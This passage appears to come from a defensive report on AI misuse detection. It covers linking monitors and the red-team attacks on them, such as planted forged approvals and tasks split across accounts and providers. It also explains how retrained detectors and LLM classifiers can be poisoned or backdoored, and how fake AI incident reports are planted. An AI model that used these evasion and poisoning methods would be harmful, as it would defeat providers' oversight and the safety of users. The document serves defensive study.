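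Linking clearly helps, at least against this attack, but it is less sure that a provider could deploy the monitor in this form. A false positive rate of 1.47% means 14,700 refusals for every million harmless conversations. With 100 harmful conversations in the million, as in the earlier base-rate example, there would be 147 wrongful refusals for each harmful conversation, even if the monitor caught every harmful one. Each wrongful refusal would also affect a user waiting for an answer, rather than just adding an alert to a reviewer's queue. It would be more sensible to send suspicious clusters to reviewers and refuse requests only when the evidence is much stronger. Grouping also makes the review manageable, since one person can judge a cluster of 200 conversations as a single case.

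The harmless traffic was also scarce by the standards of a large provider. When it was 100 times the harmful traffic, about one conversation in 100 was harmful, compared with one in 10,000 in the base-rate example. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Their headline figures don't show how quickly, because the comparisons at 10 and 100 times use different false positive rates. The lead is roughly 6 to 12 percentage points at 10 times and 11 at 100 times. The advantage probably narrows because, with more harmless traffic, more innocent conversations resemble the pieces of an attack and end up among the evidence.

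One suggestion is to filter the traffic first so that harmful conversations make up a larger share of what remains. This is difficult because the attack makes its pieces look like the traffic a filter would discard. Filtering on something other than text, such as account age, may work better.

The definition of recall is also generous, because a campaign counts as caught once the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. If an operator has 20 accounts and one gets a refusal, the other 19 can continue unless the provider uses the cluster to find them. The simulated traffic may also understate the false positive rate, since collections of ordinary coding sessions probably contain few penetration testers. But gpt-4.1-mini was a cheap model even in 2025, and a stronger judge might well improve both recall and the false positive rate.

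### Two months of attacks on the monitor

The paper's strongest evidence comes from six red-teamers, testers who play the attacker, who spent two months trying to beat successive versions of the monitor. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They had more information than almost any real adversary would. They knew how the monitor worked, and a dashboard showed them each request's suspicion score and the cluster it had joined. They could also wipe the monitor's memory and start again.

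The researchers found two ways in which the monitor failed. In the first, changes of vocabulary and file names caused the embedding model to spread the pieces of one attack across several neighbouring clusters, and none of them gathered enough evidence for a prompt review. The researchers responded by matching each request to a set of related clusters instead of one. In the second, ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long and kept triggering false alarms about harmless users. The researchers now remove duplicates and show the second model only the most suspicious entries.

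Some red-teamers tried to mislead the second model by planting forged approvals and classifier results in the text it would read. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%) and missed it in the other 116, so an attacker who can tolerate losing accounts may still succeed by trying repeatedly. The monitor also caught all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within one conversation. Because the monitor kept changing during the exercise, these rates may not describe the final version.

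Repeated attempts give the monitor more evidence, however. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak reuse variants of it, even under new user IDs. The more related activity there was in other sessions, the more often the monitor flagged a harmful request. Within a single conversation, flagging rose early and then levelled off. Failed attempts can therefore make later ones easier to detect, whereas an attacker facing a detector that judges each conversation separately loses only time by failing. This advantage lasts only as long as the provider's memory of earlier activity. The red-teamers could erase that memory, and a real adversary may be able to wait until it expires.

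### Innocent users in the wrong cluster

A cluster groups people who asked for similar things, whether or not they work together. If 300 students on a security course all attempt the same hacking exercise in the same week, their separate accounts will produce overlapping requests that look more offensive in combination than they do individually. To this kind of monitor, the students closely resemble a distributed campaign. The paper's test policy forbids such exercises, so it would refuse their requests anyway, and the researchers' instructions to the second model include a warning that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

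A provider can reduce these mistakes by requiring a second, different kind of link before it acts. When Anthropic attributed three distillation campaigns to Chinese labs in February 2026, it relied on network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases on industry partners who had seen the same actors. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Suppose 1.47% of harmless conversations fall into a suspicious cluster and 1% of harmless accounts share a payment method or network with another account in that cluster. If the two were independent, requiring both would reduce false flags from 14,700 per million to 147. They aren't fully independent, because the students probably share a campus network and a deadline as well as an exercise. The second check is therefore weakest for the groups that most need it, and a reviewer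 should look for a harmless explanation that accounts for both links.

Even a correct link between accounts can mislead a provider about the people behind them. The network through which Moonshot passed its Kimi customers' requests to Claude had 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The accounts averaged five or six requests a day each, about what an ordinary user might send. Anthropic had good reason to treat them as one network, but most of the customers behind them had presumably done nothing wrong. An investigator who read all the traffic as the work of one organisation would mistake the interests of thousands of customers for Moonshot's own.

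The 15,000 users in OpenAI's case raise a similar question. The company says it is unclear whether all the operators came from a single actor, and it attributes only a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI doesn't say how many users had that link. A shared extraction pattern is good evidence that an account broke the rules but much weaker evidence of who it worked for.

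### Contaminated clusters

When a monitor judges accounts together, one user's text can affect the verdict on another user. An adversary can exploit this in at least two ways.

One option for an operator is to hide the real pieces by filling a cluster with requests that score high but turn out to be harmless on inspection. The second model reads only the most suspicious entries, so these requests could push the real pieces off its list. Removing duplicates stops this only when the operator repeats the same request. Limits per account and a few randomly chosen entries would help for the same reasons as in the review queue.

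The adversary could also try to move the cluster. If the centre is a plain average, adding 180 planted entries to a cluster of 20 would give the adversary 90% of the weight. Later pieces of the attack might then be too far from the centre to join. Matching requests to several clusters should help, since clusters near the old centre would still be considered, but Brown, Bhargav and colleagues don't report a test of this attack.

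An adversary could also use linking to harm somebody else. If they know how a rival company or a group of researchers phrase their work, they could send alarming requests in similar language until the shared cluster crosses its limit. Legitimate users would then start to get refusals for requests that had been accepted the week before. The red-teamers' second failure, in which ambiguous entries lingered and caused false alarms, suggests that this could happen even by accident. A provider can limit the damage by using a cluster as a reason to review its members, but restricting an account only if its own conversations contain evidence. The most carefully divided attacks will then sometimes escape restriction, because no single account's conversations contain such evidence.

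### Evidence held by several providers

Clustering can link accounts only within one provider's logs. Suppose a review requires five suspicious entries, and an operator divides a task into 12 parts that each leave one such entry. Running all 12 parts at one provider would trigger a review, but spreading them evenly across four providers would leave only three entries in each provider's logs, too few for a review.

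eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* summarises a warning from three US security agencies that Chinese AI companies send distillation requests directly, through cloud providers, through services that resell several models, and through grey-market proxies, and switch routes automatically when one closes. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both found Moonshot recovering hidden reasoning by carrying material between sessions, and that outside researchers had shown related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July.

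Providers exchange some evidence. OpenAI shared its findings through government channels and with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. It also worked with third-party services to disrupt accounts whose traffic passed through those services. Anthropic lists intelligence partners among its sources of leads. These exchanges concern campaigns that somebody has already noticed, but to find the 12 parts above, providers would have to compare traffic that none of them yet considers suspicious.

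Comparing customers' conversations across providers would mean pooling them, or something derived from them, among competitors. Providers could share embeddings as a compromise, but they would all need to use the same embedding model, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable. Exact fingerprints of text reveal less, but changing a single word prevents a match, as with file hashes. Sharing network addresses and payment details is more practical and exposes no conversations. It can link accounts that share infrastructure, but not those of an operator who uses separate infrastructure for each provider.

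The recipient also has to decide how far to trust what it receives. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for its attribution to Moonshot and withheld further details "for security reasons". That may be prudent, since the details would help the next operator, and companies may show each other more in private. But a provider that receives only a list of names must either take it on trust or repeat the investigation. If it bans people on trust, someone linked by mistake at one company loses access to several companies' services, and the other companies can't explain why. A shared name is better used as a reason to search one's own logs, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operator.

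Some companies hold missing evidence that they have little reason to share. Moonshot, which in July denied having built its Kimi K3 model by distillation, is a provider as well as an alleged adversary. Its logs would presumably show which customers sent the requests that reached Claude under 5,380 false names.

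## Retraining a detector on data the attacker can influence

A detector goes out of date as customers find new uses for AI and adversaries change their methods. The usual remedy is to retrain it on recent traffic, but adversaries write part of that traffic.

### Yesterday's labels in tomorrow's detector

Training data needs labels, and most of them come from the detector already in use. Take the provider from the earlier examples, whose detector catches 90 of 100 harmful conversations a day but raises 10,089 alerts, of which the staff can read only 500. Even if reviewers never make a mistake, the labels depend heavily on what the provider does with the alerts that nobody read:

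| Unread alerts | Harmful, labelled harmful | Harmful, labelled harmless | Harmless, labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as harmless | 4 or 5 | 95 or 96 | 0 |
| Count as harmful | 90 | 10 | about 9,500 |
| Stay out of the training data | 4 or 5 | 10 | 0 |

The last option is probably the best, but it still leaves about two harmful conversations labelled harmless for each one labelled correctly. The ten missed cases also tend to involve the methods the detector handles worst. If one operator's new method accounts for all ten, a month of retraining adds 300 examples in which that method is labelled harmless.

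Some detectors learn only what normal activity looks like and flag whatever departs from it. *Dynamically Modelling Heterogeneous Higher-Order Interactions for Malicious Behavior Detection in Event Logs* (Larroche, Mazel and Clémençon, 2021) describes one for computer networks. It is first trained on "supposedly benign" past events, then retrained to keep up with changes in the network. Larroche and colleagues assume that malicious events are few and distinguishable from ordinary ones. If someone was already misusing the network when those past events were recorded, the detector would learn that misuse as part of normal activity.

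An adversary can also shift the detector's picture of normal use without getting any misuse past it. Sending many harmless but slightly unusual conversations makes such conversations normal in the training data. Every label can be correct, since the planted conversations really are harmless.

### How far the baseline can drift

The simplest detector of this kind represents each conversation as a list of numbers, keeps a running average c of the conversations it has accepted, and flags any conversation farther than a distance r from c. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can move this average. They assume the attacker knows everything about the detector and can add data, but can't change or delete anyone else's.

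Suppose the detector gives each newly accepted point x a weight of 1/n:

c_new = c + (x − c)/n

Older points gradually lose weight, so the average c always reflects roughly n points. The attacker wants to move c towards the misuse. The detector flags any point farther than r from c and leaves it out of the average, so the most effective point lies exactly r from c in the direction of the misuse. It moves c by r/n. The attacker can then place the next point r from the new average, and after i points the total shift is i·r/n.

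A detector that never forgets, and that started with n points, gives the k-th new point a weight of only 1/(n + k). The shift after i points is then

r·(1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i)) ≈ r·ln(1 + i/n)

With n = 1,000, moving the average by 5r takes 5,000 points against the detector with fixed memory and 1,000·(e^5 − 1), or about 147,000, against the detector that keeps every point. Both formulas agree with Kloft and Laskov's proofs. The logarithmic formula gives an upper bound on the shift, so the attacker needs slightly more points than the second figure. Dropping the oldest point or a random one is no safer than gradually reducing the weight of all of them. Dropping the stored point nearest to the new one also allowed steady drift in Kloft and Laskov's simulations.

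The discussion so far assumes that the attacker supplies all the data, which is normal for a detector that compares each account with its own past. Suppose an account averages 100 requests a day, and the detector flags any day more than 50 requests above the average, which it updates daily by giving the new day a weight of 1/30. If the attacker sends 50 requests more than the average every day, the average rises to 350 in 150 days, and the account can then send 400 requests a day without an alert. If the detector weighted all past days equally, the same rise would take about 12 years, but the detector would also take years to adjust to an honest customer whose business had grown.

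If the average covers many customers, the attacker's points compete with everyone else's. Let the attacker supply a share v of the accepted data, and let the harmless points scatter evenly around the original centre. Once the average has moved a distance d, each of the attacker's points pushes it r/n farther, and each harmless point pulls it back by d/n on average. It stops moving when these balance:

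v·r = (1 − v)·d, so d = r·v/(1 − v)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the accepted data can shift the average by at most 0.053r, however long the attack lasts. With 50%, the maximum shift is r, and a shift of 5r would take 83%. Kloft and Laskov derive the same limit.

The limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting all the harmless points, an assumption Kloft and Laskov themselves call "rather artificial". As the average moves, some harmless points end up more than r away from it. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the average back. Suppose the attacker sends 20% of all traffic, which would allow a shift of 0.25r under the limit. If the detector rejected half of the harmless points, the attacker would supply a third of the accepted data, and the shift could grow to at least 0.5r.

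As a remedy, Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false positive rate. If it exceeds a set limit, the system reverts to a safe earlier version and stops updating for a while. With a limit of 0.5% and an attacker who sends 5% of the traffic, their bound on the average shift is 0.058r, barely more than before.

Such a small shift matters only if the misuse is already close to the boundary. Kloft and Laskov tested this with 2,950 real web requests and 20 classes of attack on web servers. The attacks lay only 0.058r to 0.179r outside the boundary, so an attacker would need to control 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to make them look normal. For one attack the formula gave 15.2%, and in simulation the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%, so the formula is quite accurate for this detector. It may be less accurate for a modern classifier, which is much more complicated than a distance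 from an average. AI misuse disguised as ordinary work is presumably close to the boundary too.

Reaching 5% of a large provider's traffic would be hard. If the provider had a million harmless conversations a day, an attacker would have to add almost 53,000 more. But a provider may keep separate baselines for different languages or uses, because programmers and novelists, for example, normally use a model differently. In a category with 2,000 harmless conversations a day, the attacker would need only about 105. An operator with 29 accounts, like the one in Bangladesh, could supply them with four conversations per account a day. Narrow baselines are better at spotting unusual behaviour, but a smaller attacker can shift them.

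### Two early poisoning experiments

Researchers ran poisoning experiments on working detectors well before language models. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores a message by its words. They assumed an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for example weekly, on all the mail it receives. Their attacker could write the body of a message but not its header, and the organisation correctly labelled every attack message as spam.

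The attack messages contained huge numbers of ordinary words. Once the filter had trained on them as spam, it treated ordinary words as signs of spam and began to keep legitimate mail out of the inbox. The training set started with 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When attack messages made up 1% of the set, the filter marked 36% of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure". The 1% figure is a little misleading because the attack messages were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

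This attack raised the filter's false positives until people would have had good reason to switch it off. It did not make the filter miss more spam. An AI provider could face the same problem if an operator filled its malicious requests with terms that penetration testers use every day. Reviewers would correctly confirm those requests as misuse, and a detector retrained on their labels might then flag more of the testers.

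Nelson and colleagues also tried to make the filter block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack messages added to a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified that message in 60% of cases. As with contaminated clusters, the attack harms someone else whose wording the attacker can predict.

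The other experiment made a detector miss attacks. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector for Abilene, a US research network with 12 main nodes. The detector summarised a week of traffic by its four main patterns of variation and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. The attacker planned to flood a victim with traffic along one route. During the week before, the attacker added highly variable traffic to that route so that the detector would treat large swings there as normal.

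On clean data, the detector missed 4% of the floods. The miss rate doubled when the attacker added an average of 4% more traffic along the route, and rose to 24% when the attacker added 10%. A slower attack, in which the attacker increased the traffic by 5% from week to week over three weeks, was more effective and raised the chance of evasion to 50%.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) explains why it helps an attacker to poison the training data gradually. The detector retrains each week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything it flagged as anomalous. It might remove a sudden jump in traffic, but a small increase stays in and makes the next week's detector more tolerant of a slightly larger one. Each time poisoned data gets through, it therefore weakens the screening meant to keep it out.

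### When the number of planted examples matters more than the share

In these older systems, an attacker's success depends mainly on the share of the training data they supply, so a provider could defend itself by collecting more clean data. This defense may not work for detectors built on language models.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested backdoor attacks in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but 250 were enough to make any of the models produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the larger models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smaller ones. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest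 model's training data.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when a developer adapts a finished model to a particular task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests but planted examples in which it complied after a trigger. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model kept refusing and did about as well on standard tests as one trained on clean data.

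A safety classifier is often a language model fine-tuned on labelled conversations. If it behaved like the Llama model, a rule that no customer may supply more than 0.1% of the training data would offer little protection, because 0.1% of a million conversations is 1,000. The attacker would still need harmful conversations to be labelled harmless, which can happen during retraining if the detector missed them. An attacker who got ten harmful conversations a day past the detector, each containing the same phrase, would have 250 mislabelled examples after 25 days.

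This is an extrapolation. Souly and colleagues studied models that write text, and a classifier might need far more or far fewer poisoned examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, and they did not test whether backdoors planted early in training survive realistic safety training. But the result is a good reason to count the suspicious examples in a training set as well as calculating their percentage.

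### Limiting what any one source can do

Replacing averages with medians makes a detector less sensitive to extreme values. The 2009 *Antidote* detector measures the spread of traffic in the Abilene data with a statistic based on medians. Rubinstein and colleagues found that it resisted poisoning much better than the original detector and was almost as accurate when nobody was attacking. The original did little better than random guessing when attackers planted moderate amounts of traffic.

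An attacker can still shift a median, because the attacker's points don't have to be extreme. Suppose harmless values follow a bell curve and the detector flags anything more than three standard deviations from the centre. An attacker with 5% of the data, all at that threshold, shifts an average by 0.16 standard deviations and a median by 0.07. The median's advantage disappears as the attacker's share approaches half, which is quite possible in a narrow category.

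Trimmed estimates, which discard the highest and lowest few percent of values before averaging, fail when the attacker keeps their values just within the range that is kept. They also discard data from honest people with unusual habits. If penetration testers make up 1% of customers and the provider trims 5%, trimming may remove all of the testers' data, and the detector will then keep flagging their normal work.

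A cap on each account's influence stops a busy account from dominating the data. Suppose the provider has 200,000 honest accounts and takes one conversation a day from each. The operator with 29 accounts would then have negligible influence. A network of 20,000 fraudulent accounts, about the size of the one Anthropic reported, would still supply 9% of the data and could shift an average by 0.1r. In Kloft and Laskov's tests, four of the 20 web attacks lay less than 0.1r from the boundary. The provider should therefore apply the cap to groups of linked accounts, though how well this works depends on how accurately it can link them.

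Weighting by provenance gives more influence to data from customers the provider has reason to trust, such as companies that have passed identity checks and paid their bills for years. An attacker then gains little by buying thousands of new accounts. Stolen credentials defeat this defence, since data from the hacktivist who collected exposed API keys would have been given the same weight as data from the keys' owners. The weighting also biases the detector towards established customers, and a student or a new company might trigger more false alerts because the training data has few customers like them. Trusted customers with zero data retention would be missing from the data.

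### Checking data before and after it goes in

The provider can also hold new data back before training on it. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing it, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate reliably. A longer delay leaves more time for tips and investigations to expose an operator, whose conversations the provider can then relabel or remove. But if nobody finds the operator during the delay, the detector still trains on those conversations. A three-week campaign like the one against Abilene would outlast a 24-hour delay.

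Finding an operator after the detector has trained on their conversations still helps if the provider can undo the damage. The provider needs to know which conversations trained each version of the detector, so that it can remove the operator's and retrain. This is harder if it deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days. If it bans the operator in March, it may no longer have the other conversations it needs to rebuild February's training set.

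Nelson and colleagues tested a more direct check, which trained a small filter with and without each new message, compared the two versions on 50 other messages, and rejected the new message if it made the filter too much less accurate. In a small preliminary trial, this caught every message stuffed with ordinary words and wrongly rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against messages aimed at a particular email, because the harm would appear only when that email arrived, and nothing like it was among the 50.

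A backdoor will probably get past this kind of check for the same reason, unless the test includes the trigger. Gradual poisoning can get past it too. Suppose the provider accepts any weekly update that lowers recall by less than one percentage point. Twenty updates that each lower recall by half a point would all pass, and together they would take it from 90% to 80%. The provider should therefore compare each update with a fixed older version as well as with last week's.

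That comparison requires a protected reference set of confirmed cases and harmless conversations that people have labelled carefully and that never enter the training data. Customers can't add to the set, so planted traffic can't change it. However, it contains only the kinds of misuse that somebody has already caught, and it becomes outdated. Retraining can then make a detector worse at catching current misuse without lowering its score on the older cases. When the provider adds new cases to keep the set current, it needs to check carefully where those came from too, since an adversary may have planted some of them.

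Labels from random audits don't depend on what the detector flagged, so they can correct some of its mistakes. They are most useful for learning what harmless use looks like. They supply almost no examples of misuse, because so few unflagged conversations are harmful. They also can't stop an attacker who moves the baseline with harmless conversations, because a careful auditor would label those harmless.

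Caps on linked accounts and comparison with a fixed reference set seem the most useful of these measures to start with, because the caps limit how much one operator can contribute to the training data and the comparison can reveal damage from poisoning that nobody noticed at the time. Neither would reliably find a backdoor. To find one, a provider would have to search the training data for phrases that are common among conversations with the same label but rare elsewhere, and an attacker could make this difficult by choosing an ordinary phrase.

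### Updating quickly or resisting poisoning

A detector that updates quickly adapts sooner to changes in honest use, but it also absorbs planted data sooner. Suppose a new model release changes honest use overnight. With a fixed memory of n data points, the detector's running average moves halfway to the new level after about 0.69n points. That takes about 17 hours if n is one day's traffic, and about three weeks if n is 30 days' traffic. During those three weeks, many honest customers may set off alerts.

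An attacker with 5% of the data gets half of their eventual shift after about 0.73n points, which is nearly as fast as the honest change. The detector can't follow the honest change quickly and the planted one slowly, because it gives both the same weight. The final shift is 0.053r with either memory, so a longer memory doesn't reduce what a patient attacker can eventually achieve, but it gives the provider three weeks to notice instead of most of a day.

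The rule that stops updates when false positives rise has the same conflict. A new model release, like an attack, could push the false positive rate over the limit, so the detector might stop updating just when it most needs to. Kloft and Laskov count the attack as a failure once the rule stops the updates, which is right if the attacker wants to move the baseline. But an adversary who is about to switch to a new method might prefer a detector that has stopped learning, and could trigger the rule on purpose.

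A detector that is never updated can't be poisoned, but adversaries can study it for as long as they like. Larroche and colleagues treat the balance between new and old data as a setting the operator can tune. They aim to track legitimate changes in the network, and the setting that does this best may adapt too quickly if someone is planting data.

A provider can run two detectors that learn at different speeds. One learns quickly, but only from misuse that a reviewer has confirmed. The other slowly learns what normal use looks like, from capped and delayed data. A conversation goes to review if either detector flags it. The provider can then respond to a new attack within days, without letting a week of planted traffic change what counts as normal. An operator can still poison the fast detector by filling real misuse with innocent language, the kind of attack that made SpamBayes unusable.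 Its alerts should therefore never lead straight to a ban.

It also helps to keep an old version of the detector running alongside the current one. If only the old version flags a conversation, retraining has made the detector accept it. Most of these conversations will probably reflect honest changes in how people use AI, and reviewers can read a sample of them. If many come from a few linked accounts, someone may have been deliberately shifting the detector's baseline.

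## Checking public reports for false and planted incidents

Editors of public incident databases work from published reports and submissions, which an adversary can write or forge. Whether a false report becomes an entry depends on how the database's editors find and edit their material.

### How the databases build their records

People curate the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and each incident has at least one report behind it, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The database's account of its own history says that collectors found the early entries by searching Google and reading whatever looked relevant on the first three pages of results. The database now invites anyone to submit reports, and a leaderboard encourages people to send more.

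Under Atherton and McGregor's procedure, editors save the source as a report, then either attach it to an existing incident or create a new one. A second outlet's story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response to the same event counts as another report, not another incident. To find existing entries, editors search for names, places, alternative spellings and distinctive phrases. At least one source must clearly support the date, the system, how the harm happened and the harm itself. A single convincing fake article could therefore be enough, since it could support all four.

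The OECD's monitor takes its incidents from the news and uses language models for most of the sorting. A service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small model discards the ones that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards, and a larger one classifies the rest. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles, which the system picks from different outlets based on how highly each outlet ranks in its country. Finally, the system finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

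The OECD doesn't verify what the articles say. Its labelling rule could also help someone who wants to play down a real incident. If three articles cover an incident and the models classify two of them as describing a hazard, the OECD labels the whole event a hazard. An adversary who could place articles in outlets that Event Registry follows might therefore need only two that describe the harm as merely possible. This attack is hypothetical, but it would require no access to the OECD's systems.

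The AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, also accepts submissions from the public. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. Under that definition, an event that a company keeps secret isn't an incident.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents by who or what caused them, whether the cause was intentional, and when it arose. It also assigns them to seven broad areas of risk with 24 subdivisions. These labels help researchers compare incidents, but they aren't evidence that an incident happened, because a false report can be classified as precisely as a true one.

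### False reports that people have planted

In June 2024 an X account that had often supported Donald Trump posted what looked like an error message, partly in Russian, saying that its ChatGPT credits had expired. Many people took this as proof of Russian interference in the US election. According to the Daily Dot's *OpenAI says ChatGPT-using 'Russian troll' was elaborate, U.S-based hoax*, OpenAI later found that the message could not have come from its models and that the activity probably originated in the United States. The same account had used OpenAI's models for earlier posts, apparently to start arguments, so anyone who checked only whether it used ChatGPT might have wrongly confirmed the story.

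The X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data also invented an incident. Some said the leak had harmed their lives. The accounts that OpenAI examined most closely were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI found no sign that the story had spread beyond X or that any genuine account with a large audience had repeated it. It gave the campaign the lowest of six ratings on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads.

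These claims were about OpenAI, which is also the source for saying they were false, and outsiders can't check its systems for a leak. Its evidence that the accounts were inauthentic is stronger, because X users could see much of the same activity. Even a real leak might not have qualified for the AI Incident Database, since Atherton and McGregor require the AI system itself to have contributed to the harm. A chatbot that showed one user's conversations to another would meet that requirement, but a stolen customer file probably wouldn't.

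Neither OpenAI nor the Daily Dot reports that these stories ended up in an incident database. The stories are evidence that people invent AI incidents, but not that anyone has planted one in such a database.

Other operations used channels that the databases rely on, though not to plant AI incidents. The Iranian operation with seven invented journalists had ChatGPT compare its drafts with each outlet's submission requirements and then write an email to the editor. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* reports that one article reached a local newspaper, the Port St. Joe Star, through an organisation called PeaceVoice. The newspaper had worked with PeaceVoice for years, so the publisher didn't check who the writer was. An invented AI incident could take the same route, but it would probably be harder to place than commentary on a war,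 because a news story has to name people and places that an editor can call.

The Russian operation in Latin America went further and staged an event. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. A Polish news report on it led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. Both reports could be accurate about the event and still mislead readers, who could not know who was behind it.

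Adversaries also try to get true reports removed. The Chinese official's ChatGPT diary, for example, described an attempt to get accounts removed using forged US county court documents. According to OpenAI, the diary quoted a security official as saying that nobody had carried the attempt through, though it "showed potential". OpenAI doesn't document any case of a platform removing an account because of the forgeries.

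The same user described a campaign against Hui Bo, a critic of the Chinese government on X. Operators claimed to have provoked him into arguments, filed thousands of complaints about his replies, and created dozens of accounts that looked like his. By late November 2025, X had restricted his account, and lookalike accounts appeared at the top of a search for his name. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints caused the restriction. If operators did the same to someone who had posted the only public evidence of an AI incident, an editor searching for the post might find an impostor's account instead.

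### What the press misses and what gets counted twice

The OECD acknowledges that its monitor covers only some AI incidents and hazards. Sidhu and colleagues note that when an incident's effects are diffuse, developers and deployers may be unable to detect it, and the only evidence comes from the people affected. Those people may not know that an AI system was involved. For example, users of the China-based studio's dating apps had little reason to report an AI incident, because the studio told them they were talking to humans.

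Journalists also tend to prefer stories about well-known companies. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year, 100 involving famous companies and 900 involving obscure ones. If the press covers 10% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, it will report ten incidents at famous companies and four or five at obscure ones. Famous companies then account for 10% of all incidents but 69% of those reported. Search results and outlet rankings may skew the selection further, because both give more weight to what is already prominent.

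Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's material into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage is growing for some, shrinking for some, and fluctuating for others. A theme's share can shrink even while the harm grows. For example, if reports about health rise from 100 to 120 while all reports rise from 1,000 to 2,000, the share for health falls from 10% to 6%.

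A single incident can also appear several times. The OECD's system adds articles to an event for four days and is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. A chatbot failure in March, a lawsuit about it in June and a verdict the next year could become three events if the check for similar summaries doesn't connect them. An adversary could exploit the four-day window by having the same false story published every week or so.

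The AI Incident Database's rule about later reports prevents most double counting. But the database allows an entry for a whole campaign alongside entries for individual incidents within it, so anyone who adds up the entries may count some harm twice.

### How much another report adds

Corroboration works by multiplying odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A report changes the odds by the factor

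L = P(report | the incident happened) / P(report | it did not happen)

If a report would appear half the time when an incident is real and one time in ten when it isn't, L is 5. Suppose that the odds before any report are 1 to 20. For reports that are independent of each other, the factors multiply:

| Reports | Odds | Probability that the incident happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
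| One | 5 to 20 | 20% |
| Two independent reports | 25 to 20 | 56% |
| Three independent reports | 125 to 20 | 86% |
| One report and two reprints of it | 5 to 20 | 20% |

The reprints add no evidence because they would appear whether or not the original report was accurate. An editor who mistook them for independent reports would believe a claim that is probably false.

Even reports that look independent are worth less if an adversary might have planted all of them. Suppose that one false claim in 100 comes from someone who arranges all three reports. The probability of seeing three reports about a false claim is then

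0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.011

If the incident is real, the probability of getting all three reports is 0.5³, or 0.125. Together the reports now multiply the odds that it happened by about 11 instead of 125, which makes the probability 36% instead of 86%. If the adversary can supply as many reports as the editor asks for, no number of reports can multiply the odds by more than 100, so the probability stays at or below 83%. To go higher, the editor needs a kind of evidence that the adversary can't produce.

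Flooding a database with false submissions also lowers the starting odds that any claim is true. In a queue with 50 true claims and 1,000 false ones, those odds are 1 to 20. If an adversary submits another 1,000 false claims, the odds drop to 1 to 40. The probability that a claim is true then falls from 86% to 76% if it has three independent reports, and from 20% to 11% if it has only one. The flood therefore does the most harm to people with true claims but little evidence, even if editors reject all of the adversary's claims.

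All these numbers are invented, and real reports vary widely in strength as evidence. An article by a reporter who has read the court file should raise the odds that a claim is true much more than an anonymous post should. An editor who can't estimate either effect in numbers can still ask how likely each report would be if the claim were false.

### A procedure for checking a report

Suppose that three newspapers report that a fraudster cloned a manager's voice and persuaded an employee to transfer €200,000.

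The editor should first trace the story to its source by following links, quotations and shared wording. Atherton and McGregor prefer the earliest reliable source that isn't behind a paywall. That is a good place to start, but an early article may depend on a post or a press release, so the editor has to keep tracing the story until they find someone who claims first-hand knowledge.

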